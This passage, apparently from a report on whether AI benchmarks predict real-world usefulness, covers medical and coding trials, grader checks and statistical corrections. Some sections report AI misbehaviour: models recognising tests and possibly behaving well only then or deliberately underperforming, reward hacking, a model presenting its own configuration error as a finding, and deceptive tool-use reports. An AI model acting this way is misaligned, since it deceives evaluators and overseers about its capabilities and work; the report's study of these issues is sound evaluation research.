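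Bean and colleagues then checked whether standard tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions, but participants using it had a success rate below 20%.

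Simulated patients were not a much better guide to how real participants would perform. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its results showed no relationship with real participants' results across the scenarios. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship, but the simulation was clearly too optimistic on average.

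Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI assistance did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays, and another in which it made physicians only slightly better at diagnosis. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

Newer models would probably score higher on the scenarios by themselves, but it's less clear whether people using them would do better. That depends on whether the models ask about missing symptoms and make their most important advice stand out, which exam questions don't measure.

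### Developers who felt faster

Chowdhury and Kumar's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* contrasts the impressive SWE-bench results of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, with hands-on trials in which it performed unevenly and got stuck in slow, error-prone loops. However, they give no figures, and their company builds evaluation tools. A randomized trial by METR is much better evidence.

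For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. When they could use it, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved over 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

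The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

A model can pass SWE-bench's tests without saving time for someone who already knows the code very well, so the trial doesn't contradict the benchmark. These developers could often write a fix quickly themselves, so the time they spent prompting, waiting for and correcting the AI could outweigh any time it saved. They also worked to standards that the models couldn't easily infer, and accepted less than half of the code the models generated. A beginner working on unfamiliar code might have been faster with the AI.

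METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true benefit could be much larger than measured.

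The 19% slowdown is now out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. The gap between measured and perceived speed is a more lasting concern, because newer models don't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed. A company that surveys its staff to find out whether AI saves time could get the wrong answer in either direction.

### Office and research work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

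Epoch's staff graded the outputs against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. They would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

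In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator checking only whether the report was clear and complete could easily miss this error, because it is in the interpretation of the data.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

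The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2's score at 174, then a record. Two models with the same overall score can still suit different jobs, because a single index can hide differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering.

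Chance may also contribute. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then be fairly convincing, but its size would be uncertain.

Another test of professional work reversed the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they rated it poorly at software engineering. Epoch's result is good evidence about which model would be more useful at Epoch, but much weaker evidence about which would be more useful at a law firm.

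### Why results in use differ

Missing context explains part of these results. A fair benchmark has to include everything a system needs to know, but real work often depends on things nobody has written down. METR's developers knew their projects' unwritten standards, and Epoch's designers knew from experience how much information a chart should contain. Claude Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graph when it was given many examples of Epoch's style.

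The user also affects the result. A benchmark sends the question straight to the model and the answer straight to the grader, but in practice a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. In the medical trial, some participants left out important symptoms and some ignored correct advice. Improving the model's knowledge would not have helped in either case.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, sort such gaps into three kinds. They base this on a collection of cases that they count as 28, 25 or 24 in different parts of the paper. The evidence behind some of the cases is weaker than their summaries imply:

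| Kind of gap | Meaning | Example from their collection | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | People treat an easy measurement as if it were the quality that matters | About 40% of GitHub Copilot's code contained a security weakness | The original 2021 study chose programming tasks that invite such weaknesses, so the rate for ordinary code could be quite different |
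| Temporal collapse | People take short-term or assisted success for lasting ability | AI summaries may harm memory by sparing students the effort of recall | The cited experiments, from 2006 and 2011, showed that recall helps memory but did not test AI |
| Distributional concealment | A good average hides failures for some groups or places | Software selected too few Black patients for extra care | The finding is well supported, but it is also a case of proxy displacement, since the software used cost to stand for need |

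Mondal and Bhardwaj also write that Epic's first sepsis model "incorrectly" alerted on 18% of patients. That figure includes correct alerts, and the model falsely alerted on about 16% of patients. Their overview doesn't assign the model to any of their three kinds, but it fits two, because Epic's billing codes were a poor stand-in for clinical sepsis and the model was tested at too few sites to show how much results would vary between hospitals.

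The three kinds overlap, so they are more useful as questions to ask about an evaluation than as categories for counting failures. They also leave out some of what went wrong in the medical trial. The models' scores on the scenarios measured medical knowledge reasonably well, and performance dropped mostly because of the conversation.

Their remedy is to measure "utility", the change in what a person can do because of the system:

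utility = ability after using the system − ability before

The formula measures immediate help, as METR's trial did, if "before" means what the person could do at the same moment without AI. If "before" means what the person could do before ever using AI, and the "after" test is also done without AI, it measures whether the person has learned something or lost a skill.

An AI system can improve students' performance while they use it but reduce how much they learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Testing only the practice sessions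 would have led to the conclusion that the ordinary chatbot was good for learning.

### Models that recognize a test

A system may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

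Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the best models of 2026, did so with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The researchers asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, so the results show that models can recognise tests but not that they behave differently when they do.

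If models do behave differently when they recognize a test, the error can be large. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 5% of real tasks. It recognizes 80% of tests and takes no shortcuts in those, but takes them at its usual rate in the other 20%. Evaluators would observe shortcuts in only 1% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct this.

Test recognition is a bigger problem for safety tests than for most tests of skill. A model that recognizes a mathematics benchmark still has to solve the problems, although it may try harder or recall the answers. But it can pass a safety test it recognizes by behaving well only during the test. It could also hide a skill by deliberately failing, so the test would understate what it can do.

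### When tests understate performance in use

Tests can also understate what models can do for more ordinary reasons. One is that a model's results depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index was launched, according to a passage reposted by Human Progress, but the rate has since risen rapidly with newer models and stronger scaffolds.

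In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety says it now runs each model in the strongest scaffold available for its family, which is closer to how people use the models for real work. Some of the reported increase may come from better testing conditions rather than better models. A customer with a poor scaffold may also not get the published result.

Epoch's scores are biased in a different way, understating how much of its work AI can handle. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but the average score could then stay low even as Epoch automates more of its work.

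Defenders of these systems often argue that better prompts and feedback would close much of the gap, and the evidence partly supports them. METR expected this to be true of the patches that maintainers had rejected, and some participants in the medical trial successfully steered a chatbot away from its mistakes. Simulated patients using the same three models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants, which gives a rough idea of how much a better conversation could help. Some of that advantage may have come from the medical knowledge of GPT-4o, which played the patients and had been instructed not to use that knowledge.

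The reply is stronger for professionals than for the public, because a company can train its staff to write good prompts, but a health service can't expect every patient to write them. If a system works only when experts prompt it, the evidence supports only the claim that it works for experts.

Feedback also takes time, which the evaluator has to count. Suppose a report takes an employee five hours to write. An AI draft that fails Epoch's standard might take one hour to check and two to fix, which would still save two hours. If checking and fixing took six hours, the employee would lose an hour. Epoch's grades can't be used to tell these cases apart, because they measure whether a draft is good enough to use as it is. Employees may also misjudge whether the draft saved them time, as METR's developers did.

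## Which checks reveal what a metric or a set of labels is missing?

Studies of systems in use can take months, and they often come after people have started relying on the system. Evaluators can check a grader or a set of labels directly, sometimes within days. Each check detects some kinds of error and misses others, so the right choice depends on which errors the evaluator suspects.

### Blinded expert reading

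The most direct check is to have experts read outputs that scored well. Evaluators mix a random sample of outputs the grader passed with some known-good ones as controls. They hide which is which and ask the experts whether they would accept each output in their own work.

The controls show how strict the experts are. Accepting 45% of the passing outputs is a poor result if the experts accept 95% of the controls, but a much better one if they accept only half. METR used human patches as controls and divided the acceptance rate for AI work by the rate for the controls. This assumes that experts wrongly reject good AI work as often as they wrongly reject good human work.

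This check finds false passes. To find false fails too, evaluators have to include outputs the grader rejected. Rare flaws are easy to miss in either group. If 2% of passing outputs are seriously wrong, an expert who reads a random sample of 50 passing outputs has a 36% chance of seeing no serious errors.

Some flaws don't show in the output. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University assessed 135 papers written by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114. The article says the work highlights the limits of checking only the final manuscript. An invented experiment can read like a real one, so experts may also need to check the code, the data and a record of what the agent did.

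### Planted errors

To test whether experts are too lenient, evaluators need outputs that they know are bad, because known-good controls can't show this. The easiest way to get bad outputs is to damage good ones. An evaluator could take 40 accurate court summaries and change one fact in each of 20, for example by replacing "upheld" with "lifted". A grader's catch rate is the share of altered summaries it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of untouched summaries it rejects. Evaluators need both rates because a grader that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

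Even experts can do badly on this test. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to a journal's reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two.

AI verifiers have improved quickly at finding known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors they detect in research papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025 the first reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a set of papers with one error each. The 99% figure doesn't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises, because the researchers measured precision, the share of a verifier's reports that are valid, on an earlier model, Codex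 5.5.

Evaluators can test a set of unit tests in the same way, by writing wrong programs and checking whether any pass. The LessWrong post *Every benchmark is broken* quotes a coding benchmark's creators describing this process at Codeforces, a programming contest site that supplied many of their problems. Expert testers design extreme inputs, and the problem's author has to keep improving the tests until they reject every flawed solution the testers can think of.

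That last condition is the main weakness of planted errors. Evaluators plant the errors they can imagine, which may be easier to spot than the ones systems make. A grader that catches every altered date may still miss a misleading omission. Small samples also make the estimated catch rate imprecise. If a grader catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

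### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Teams sometimes try to estimate how many errors remain without planting any. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If annotator A finds *a* errors, annotator B finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

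total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose there are 30 errors and two annotators, each with an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error. Each annotator finds about 10, both find about 3.3 of the same errors, and the estimate is 10 × 10 / 3.3, or about 30.

The method fails in the earlier example of 100 chatbot answers, where both annotators found the same 10 obvious errors and missed the same 20 subtle ones. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 errors. The team would conclude that it had found every error, because the annotators' lists overlap completely, just as they would if neither annotator had missed anything.

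The estimate improves little if the annotators catch a few of the subtle errors. If each annotator also has an independent 10% chance of finding each subtle error, each finds 12 errors on average and they share 10.2. The estimated total is 12 × 12 / 10.2, or about 14.1 errors. The annotators have found 13.8 between them, so almost none seem to be left, although about 16 remain.

The estimate can also be too high. If one annotator concentrates on dates and the other on quotations, they might each find 10 errors but have only one in common, which gives an estimate of 100. A team can't tell from the two annotators' counts alone whether the estimate is too high or too low. Planting errors can help, since a team that plants 20 subtle errors and finds only two of them knows it is missing a lot.

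### A second panel of a different kind

Evaluators can look for what all the annotators on a panel miss by having a second panel label the same sample separately and comparing the results. The second panel should differ from the first in some way that could affect their labels, such as training, language, working conditions or access to sources.

Noise limits how well two panels can agree, so evaluators should first calculate the highest correlation they could expect. If the panels' average ratings have measurement reliabilities of *R*₁ and *R*₂, that maximum is √(*R*₁ × *R*₂). For the relevance ratings that Narayanan compared in SummEval, the maximum was about 0.77, but the actual correlation was 0.07.

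Another check is to compare the labels with scores from AI judges of increasing size. Narayanan scored the same summaries with six versions of one model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average correlation with the experts' labels rose from 0.13 to 0.55, though not at every step, while correlation with the crowdworkers' labels never exceeded 0.053. When a much more capable judge agrees no better with a set of labels, that is a reason to doubt the labels, though they could also be measuring something real that the judge can't detect.

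A second panel shows that two groups measure different things, but not which group is right. It also doesn't reveal errors that both groups make. For example, a panel of doctors and a panel of patients may both accept an invented citation if neither looks it up.

### Do the ratings distinguish systems at all?

Evaluators who want to rank systems can test whether the ratings depend on the system in the first place. The statistic for this is eta squared (*η*²), the share of the variance in ratings that lies between groups:

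*η*² = variation between the groups' averages / total variation

Suppose two systems each summarize an easy article and a hard one. If both systems get a 4 on the easy article and a 2 on the hard one, their averages are equal, so *η*² for systems is 0. If one system gets a 4 on both articles and the other gets a 2 on both, *η*² is 1.

Even random ratings give a value slightly above zero. With *k* systems and *N* ratings, the expected value is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), or 15/1,599 = 0.009 for SummEval's 16 systems and 1,600 summaries. Evaluators shuffle the systems' names many times and recalculate the value to see how high it could get by chance. This test revealed the problem with the ratings from SummEval's crowdworkers.

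The test needs no new labels, but passing it proves little. Narayanan calculated *η*² for the logarithm of summary length and got 0.339, more than the experts' average of 0.265, so a program that only counted words would pass easily. The largest AI judge also scored higher than the experts, at 0.395, and allowing for length reduced this only to 0.369. The judge isn't necessarily better than the experts, because it may be responding consistently to some other feature of each system's style.

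A low value could also mean that the systems are equally good. This is unlikely in SummEval, because the experts' ratings of the same summaries separated the systems.

### Small edits

Planting errors is one of two complementary ways to test a grader. Evaluators edit an item so that its correctness changes but its wording and formatting barely do, and a good grader should then change its verdict. They can also change the wording or formatting without affecting correctness, in which case the verdict should stay the same. Soumik's pairs of answers with the same content but different formatting were a test of the second kind.

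The method comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a way to test language systems with three types of test. The first uses simple cases that any competent system should get right. The second makes changes that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one person's name with another in a review. The third makes changes that should push the output in a known direction, such as adding an insult to a complaint. In the paper's tests, commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

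Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed a related method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts on ten datasets, often the datasets' creators, made small changes by hand to test items that usually changed the correct answer. Models scored lower on the edited items, by up to 25%.

Paired examples are useful because they remove the reward for guessing from surface features such as style. Suppose an AI judge is given 100 accurate summaries and 100 copies, each made inaccurate by changing one important word. If the judge ignores that word and gives both versions the same verdict, it is right about exactly half the summaries. If evaluators give credit only when the judge gets both members of a pair right, it scores zero.

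An edit that changes one fact may make the passage contradict itself, and a judge can then notice the contradiction without knowing which fact is true. Hand-written edits are also expensive and, like planted errors, cover only what somebody thought to test.

### Baselines that should fail

A benchmark is suspect if a system that can't have the skill being tested gets a good score. Evaluators can check for this by running deliberately useless systems, such as one that always gives the most common answer or one that does nothing.

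*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changes to a non-changeable ticket. The correct response to these requests leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never responds also passes.

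Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would be wrong, because a capable agent may earn those passes by understanding the rules and refusing. The grader can't distinguish that agent from one that has crashed, but it could if it also required a correct explanation to the customer.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers two kinds of validity and the quality of reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Zhu and colleagues found that such failures could make estimates of agents' performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

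Another useless system that can test a benchmark is one that is given only half of the question. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks this way in May 2026. In composed image retrieval, a system gets a picture and a written change, such as "Is shiny and silver with shorter sleeves", and has to find a picture that fits both.

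The researchers ran eleven models on each query once with its picture and text, once with a black square in place of the picture, and once with the text removed. They counted a query as solvable from half the input if any model placed a correct picture in its top ten using only the query's picture or only its text.

| Benchmark | Queries | Solvable from half the input | Solved only with both parts | Never solved |
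|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 4,170 | 83.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| FashionIQ | 6,003 | 32.2% | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| LaSCo | 30,031 | 38.7% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| CIRCO | 220 | 74.5% | 24.1% | 1.4% |

Pooling the models identified more such queries than any one model did, because different models exploit different shortcuts. On CIRR, the most that any single model found was 64.4%. But pooling eleven models also allows 22 chances at each query, and some of the successes can be lucky guesses. If the text narrows the field to 40 pictures, a model guessing among them has a one-in-four chance of putting the right one in its top ten. The pooled figure is therefore useful for finding suspicious queries, but it overstates how much any one model depends on shortcuts. A fairer measure of that dependence is the best text-only result on CIRR, where one model found the target 56.7% of the time without the picture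 and 70.1% with it.

Half-input tests can't show whether the remaining queries make sense, so annotators checked 4,741 of them. Only 1,689 (35.6%) were well formed, and the most common fault was that many other pictures fitted the request equally well. That percentage doesn't describe the benchmarks as a whole, because for FashionIQ and LaSCo the annotators checked equal numbers of solved and unsolved queries, although unsolved ones are much more common.

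The success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 70.1% to 24.1% on the cleaned version of CIRR. Attimonelli and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcuts had produced much of the original score. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because queries that a model can solve from half the input also tend to be easy, and removing them would lower the score even of a model that always used both halves.

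### Finding faulty questions from models' answers

Once many systems have taken a benchmark, evaluators can use their answers to look for faulty questions. Stanford University (2025) describes a method by Koyejo and Truong that flags questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then assesses the flagged questions, and people review them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it identified were flawed. After one benchmark was corrected, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top.

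A related check is to look for questions where models give the same answer but the answer key differs. Yue and Vance, at the University of Colorado Boulder, ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong in 63 of the 69 disputed cases, and that the models' shared answer was correct in 61. This supports the earlier suspicion that faulty keys make accurate models appear to share mistakes more often than they do.

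Neither check reveals much about the questions it doesn't flag. A check with 84% precision can still miss most of the faulty questions in a benchmark. If the answer key is wrong and the models share the misconception, their answers match the key and nobody reviews the question. Coding tasks with weak tests also go unflagged, because models pass them.

### Correcting a score for grader error

When evaluators know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the score. Let *p* be the true share of good outputs, *s* the share of good outputs that the grader passes and *f* the share of bad outputs that it passes. The observed pass rate is

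observed = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the grader passes 95% of good outputs (*s*) and 40% of bad ones (*f*), and 40% of outputs are actually good. The observed pass rate is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.62, which is 22 points too high. The grader also understates improvement. Each extra good output replaces a bad one that had a 40% chance of passing anyway, so the observed rate rises by only *s* − *f*, or 0.55 points, for each real point, and a true gain of 10 points appears as 5.5.

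Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that is (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.40. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The estimate becomes unreliable when *s* and *f* are close together, because the denominator is then nearly zero. The grader then passes good and bad outputs at almost the same rate, so its results contain hardly any information about output quality.

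The correction also requires *s* and *f* to be right for the system under test. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one but writes more persuasively, and the grader now passes 50% of its bad outputs. The observed rate rises to 0.68. With the old value of *f*, the formula gives 51%, a false gain of 11 points. Wen and colleagues found a larger rise in the share of bad outputs that human graders passed after a model was trained to win their approval. Evaluators therefore need to measure *s* and *f* again for each system they compare.

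### Prediction-powered inference

To estimate *s* and *f*, evaluators need some trusted labels, which raises the question of why they don't use those labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper called *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a few trusted labels with many automatic scores. The estimate is

estimate = average automatic score on all outputs + average of (trusted label − automatic score) on the labeled outputs

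The first part is precise but biased. The second part measures the bias on a random sample and removes it. Suppose a grader passes 62% of 10,000 outputs, and experts label another 200 chosen at random. The experts judge 43% of the 200 to be good, while the grader passes 64% of them. The estimated bias is 21 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 21 = 41%. The expert labels alone would have given 43%, but the grader's scores show that the sample was slightly better than average, and the method adjusts for this.

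The automatic scores help more when the grader is better. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of a poor grader. The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for a true rate of 40%, with 200 trusted labels and 10,000 automatic scores. Both graders pass 95% of good outputs.

| Method | Grader passes 40% of bad outputs | Grader passes 5% of bad outputs |
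|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correction formula, with *s* and *f* estimated from the labels | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| The same with the best weight | 2.9 | 1.6 |

With the poor grader, the correction formula is worse than ignoring the grader, because dividing by 0.55 magnifies the uncertainty in *f*. Even the best method makes the 200 labels only as informative as about 290 would be. With the good grader, the best method makes them as informative as about 940.

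Both methods inherit the errors of the trusted labels. Suppose the experts accept every good output but also a third of the bad ones. They would call 60% of the outputs good when the true figure is 40%, and both methods would estimate 60%. More automatic scores would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers often treat expert labels on a subset as the truth. Testing that assumption with planted errors or a second panel takes the least work on the small set of labels.

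### Reviews of whole benchmarks

Most benchmark users will never run these checks, so they depend on reviews by other people. *BetterBench* (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for good practice, focusing on what developers can control. Such a review can find missing documentation or results that nobody can reproduce. It is less likely to find a wrong answer key, because a benchmark can meet every procedural standard and still contain one. OpenAI had to examine individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks to estimate that about 30% of them were broken.

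Epoch AI launched its own Benchmark Reviews in October 2026. Late that month, Mantell and Stewart announced a batch covering eight benchmarks. One was rated Verified, three were rated Flawed, and four lacked enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are.

Developers could make more benchmarks reviewable by publishing the tasks, the grader, and each system's outputs. Some developers keep their tasks private to prevent contamination. They could still give reviewers confidential access, but everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

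## How can one test whether a benchmark predicts performance in use?

A benchmark with a correct answer key and an accurate grader can still be a poor guide to performance in real work. In the medical trial described earlier, models' scores on licensing-exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with those models. The direct way to test whether a benchmark predicts performance is to collect scores and real outcomes for several systems and check whether higher-scoring systems have better outcomes. Psychologists call this a test of predictive validity.

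### A study in five steps

Take the health service that wants a tool to summarize medical papers for family doctors. Its evaluators could test a summary benchmark like this:

1. **Choose an outcome in use.** They might pick the share of summaries after which a doctor can correctly list a drug's contraindications.
2. **Fix the prediction.** Before seeing any outcomes, they write down how strong a correlation they expect and how they will calculate it. Otherwise they could try ten outcomes and report the one that fits.
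3. **Score several tools on the benchmark.** A single tool has a single score, which can't correlate with anything.
4. **Collect the outcomes.** They assign tools to doctors at random, so that no tool gets the easiest papers, and hide the benchmark scores from whoever judges the results.
5. **Compare the benchmark with a simple rival.** Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any benchmark will predict something. The useful question is whether it predicts more than a general capability index does.

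The last step can change the conclusion completely. Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.70 with the outcome, the general index correlates at 0.75 with the outcome, and the two predictors correlate at 0.90 with each other. The benchmark's correlation with the outcome after allowing for the index is

(0.70 − 0.90 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.75²)) = 0.09

The benchmark looks like a good predictor, but it adds almost nothing to an index that anyone can look up.

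### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior

An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), follows most of these steps, although it compares kinds of behavior instead of systems. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. AI graders then counted the replies in 20 categories of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model's release.

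Across 60 forecasts covering three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Copying the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. The study compared the simulation with this "no change" forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall.

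The simulation was more useful when something did change. Among the 11 categories whose rates shifted by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than "no change" in 8. For shifts of that size, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it had picked because they had caused trouble before. (That comparison covers only the categories for which such prompts exist.)

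The forecasts also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. A harder problem is that the same AI graders measured both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the graders miss some kind of deception, they miss it in both, and the forecast still looks accurate.

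### How many systems are enough?

A correlation from a few systems is very imprecise. If ten tools give a correlation of 0.6, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. To calculate this, statisticians convert the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* systems. Here *z* is 0.69 and the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.05 to 1.43. Converting back gives −0.05 to 0.89.

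| Systems | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

Adding questions or users makes each tool's results more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of tools being compared. Ten versions of one company's model also provide less information than ten unrelated models.

Such numbers are easy to overread, as a 2025 competition for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance shows. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compared teams' scores on 11 public tasks with their scores on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment. The correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track. From the second figure, the paper concluded that public execution scores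 give no information about hidden performance.

The data can't support that conclusion, since the interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. With only 11 tasks, the score of a team that can solve 65% of such tasks would vary by about 14 points through luck alone. The rules also required every team to use the same language model, so the teams may not have differed much. Scores in the planning track fell by 11.3 points on average, but some of that drop was to be expected because the organizers had picked each team's best public result.

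Patel also led a June 2026 paper that makes a broader argument from this competition. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking agents by how well their positions hold up on new tasks, rather than by average score. They describe three tests of increasing difficulty:

- withholding some tasks of the same kind
- ranking agents on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and testing them on another, such as hydraulic pumps
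- rewording the tasks and adding irrelevant details

They also commit to publishing that their position was refuted if it fails conditions they set in advance. One condition is that the old and new rankings must correlate below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.

Fixing thresholds in advance is good practice, but this one is too easy to meet. Two sets of scores, each with a measurement reliability of 0.8, would correlate at only about 0.8 even if the agents' true abilities were identical on both, and that would count as support under the paper's threshold. The paper reports no new experiment and states that it has no data on outcomes in use, such as how often human operators override an agent. All three tests would show only whether one part of a benchmark predicts another.

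### Scores can fall while rankings hold

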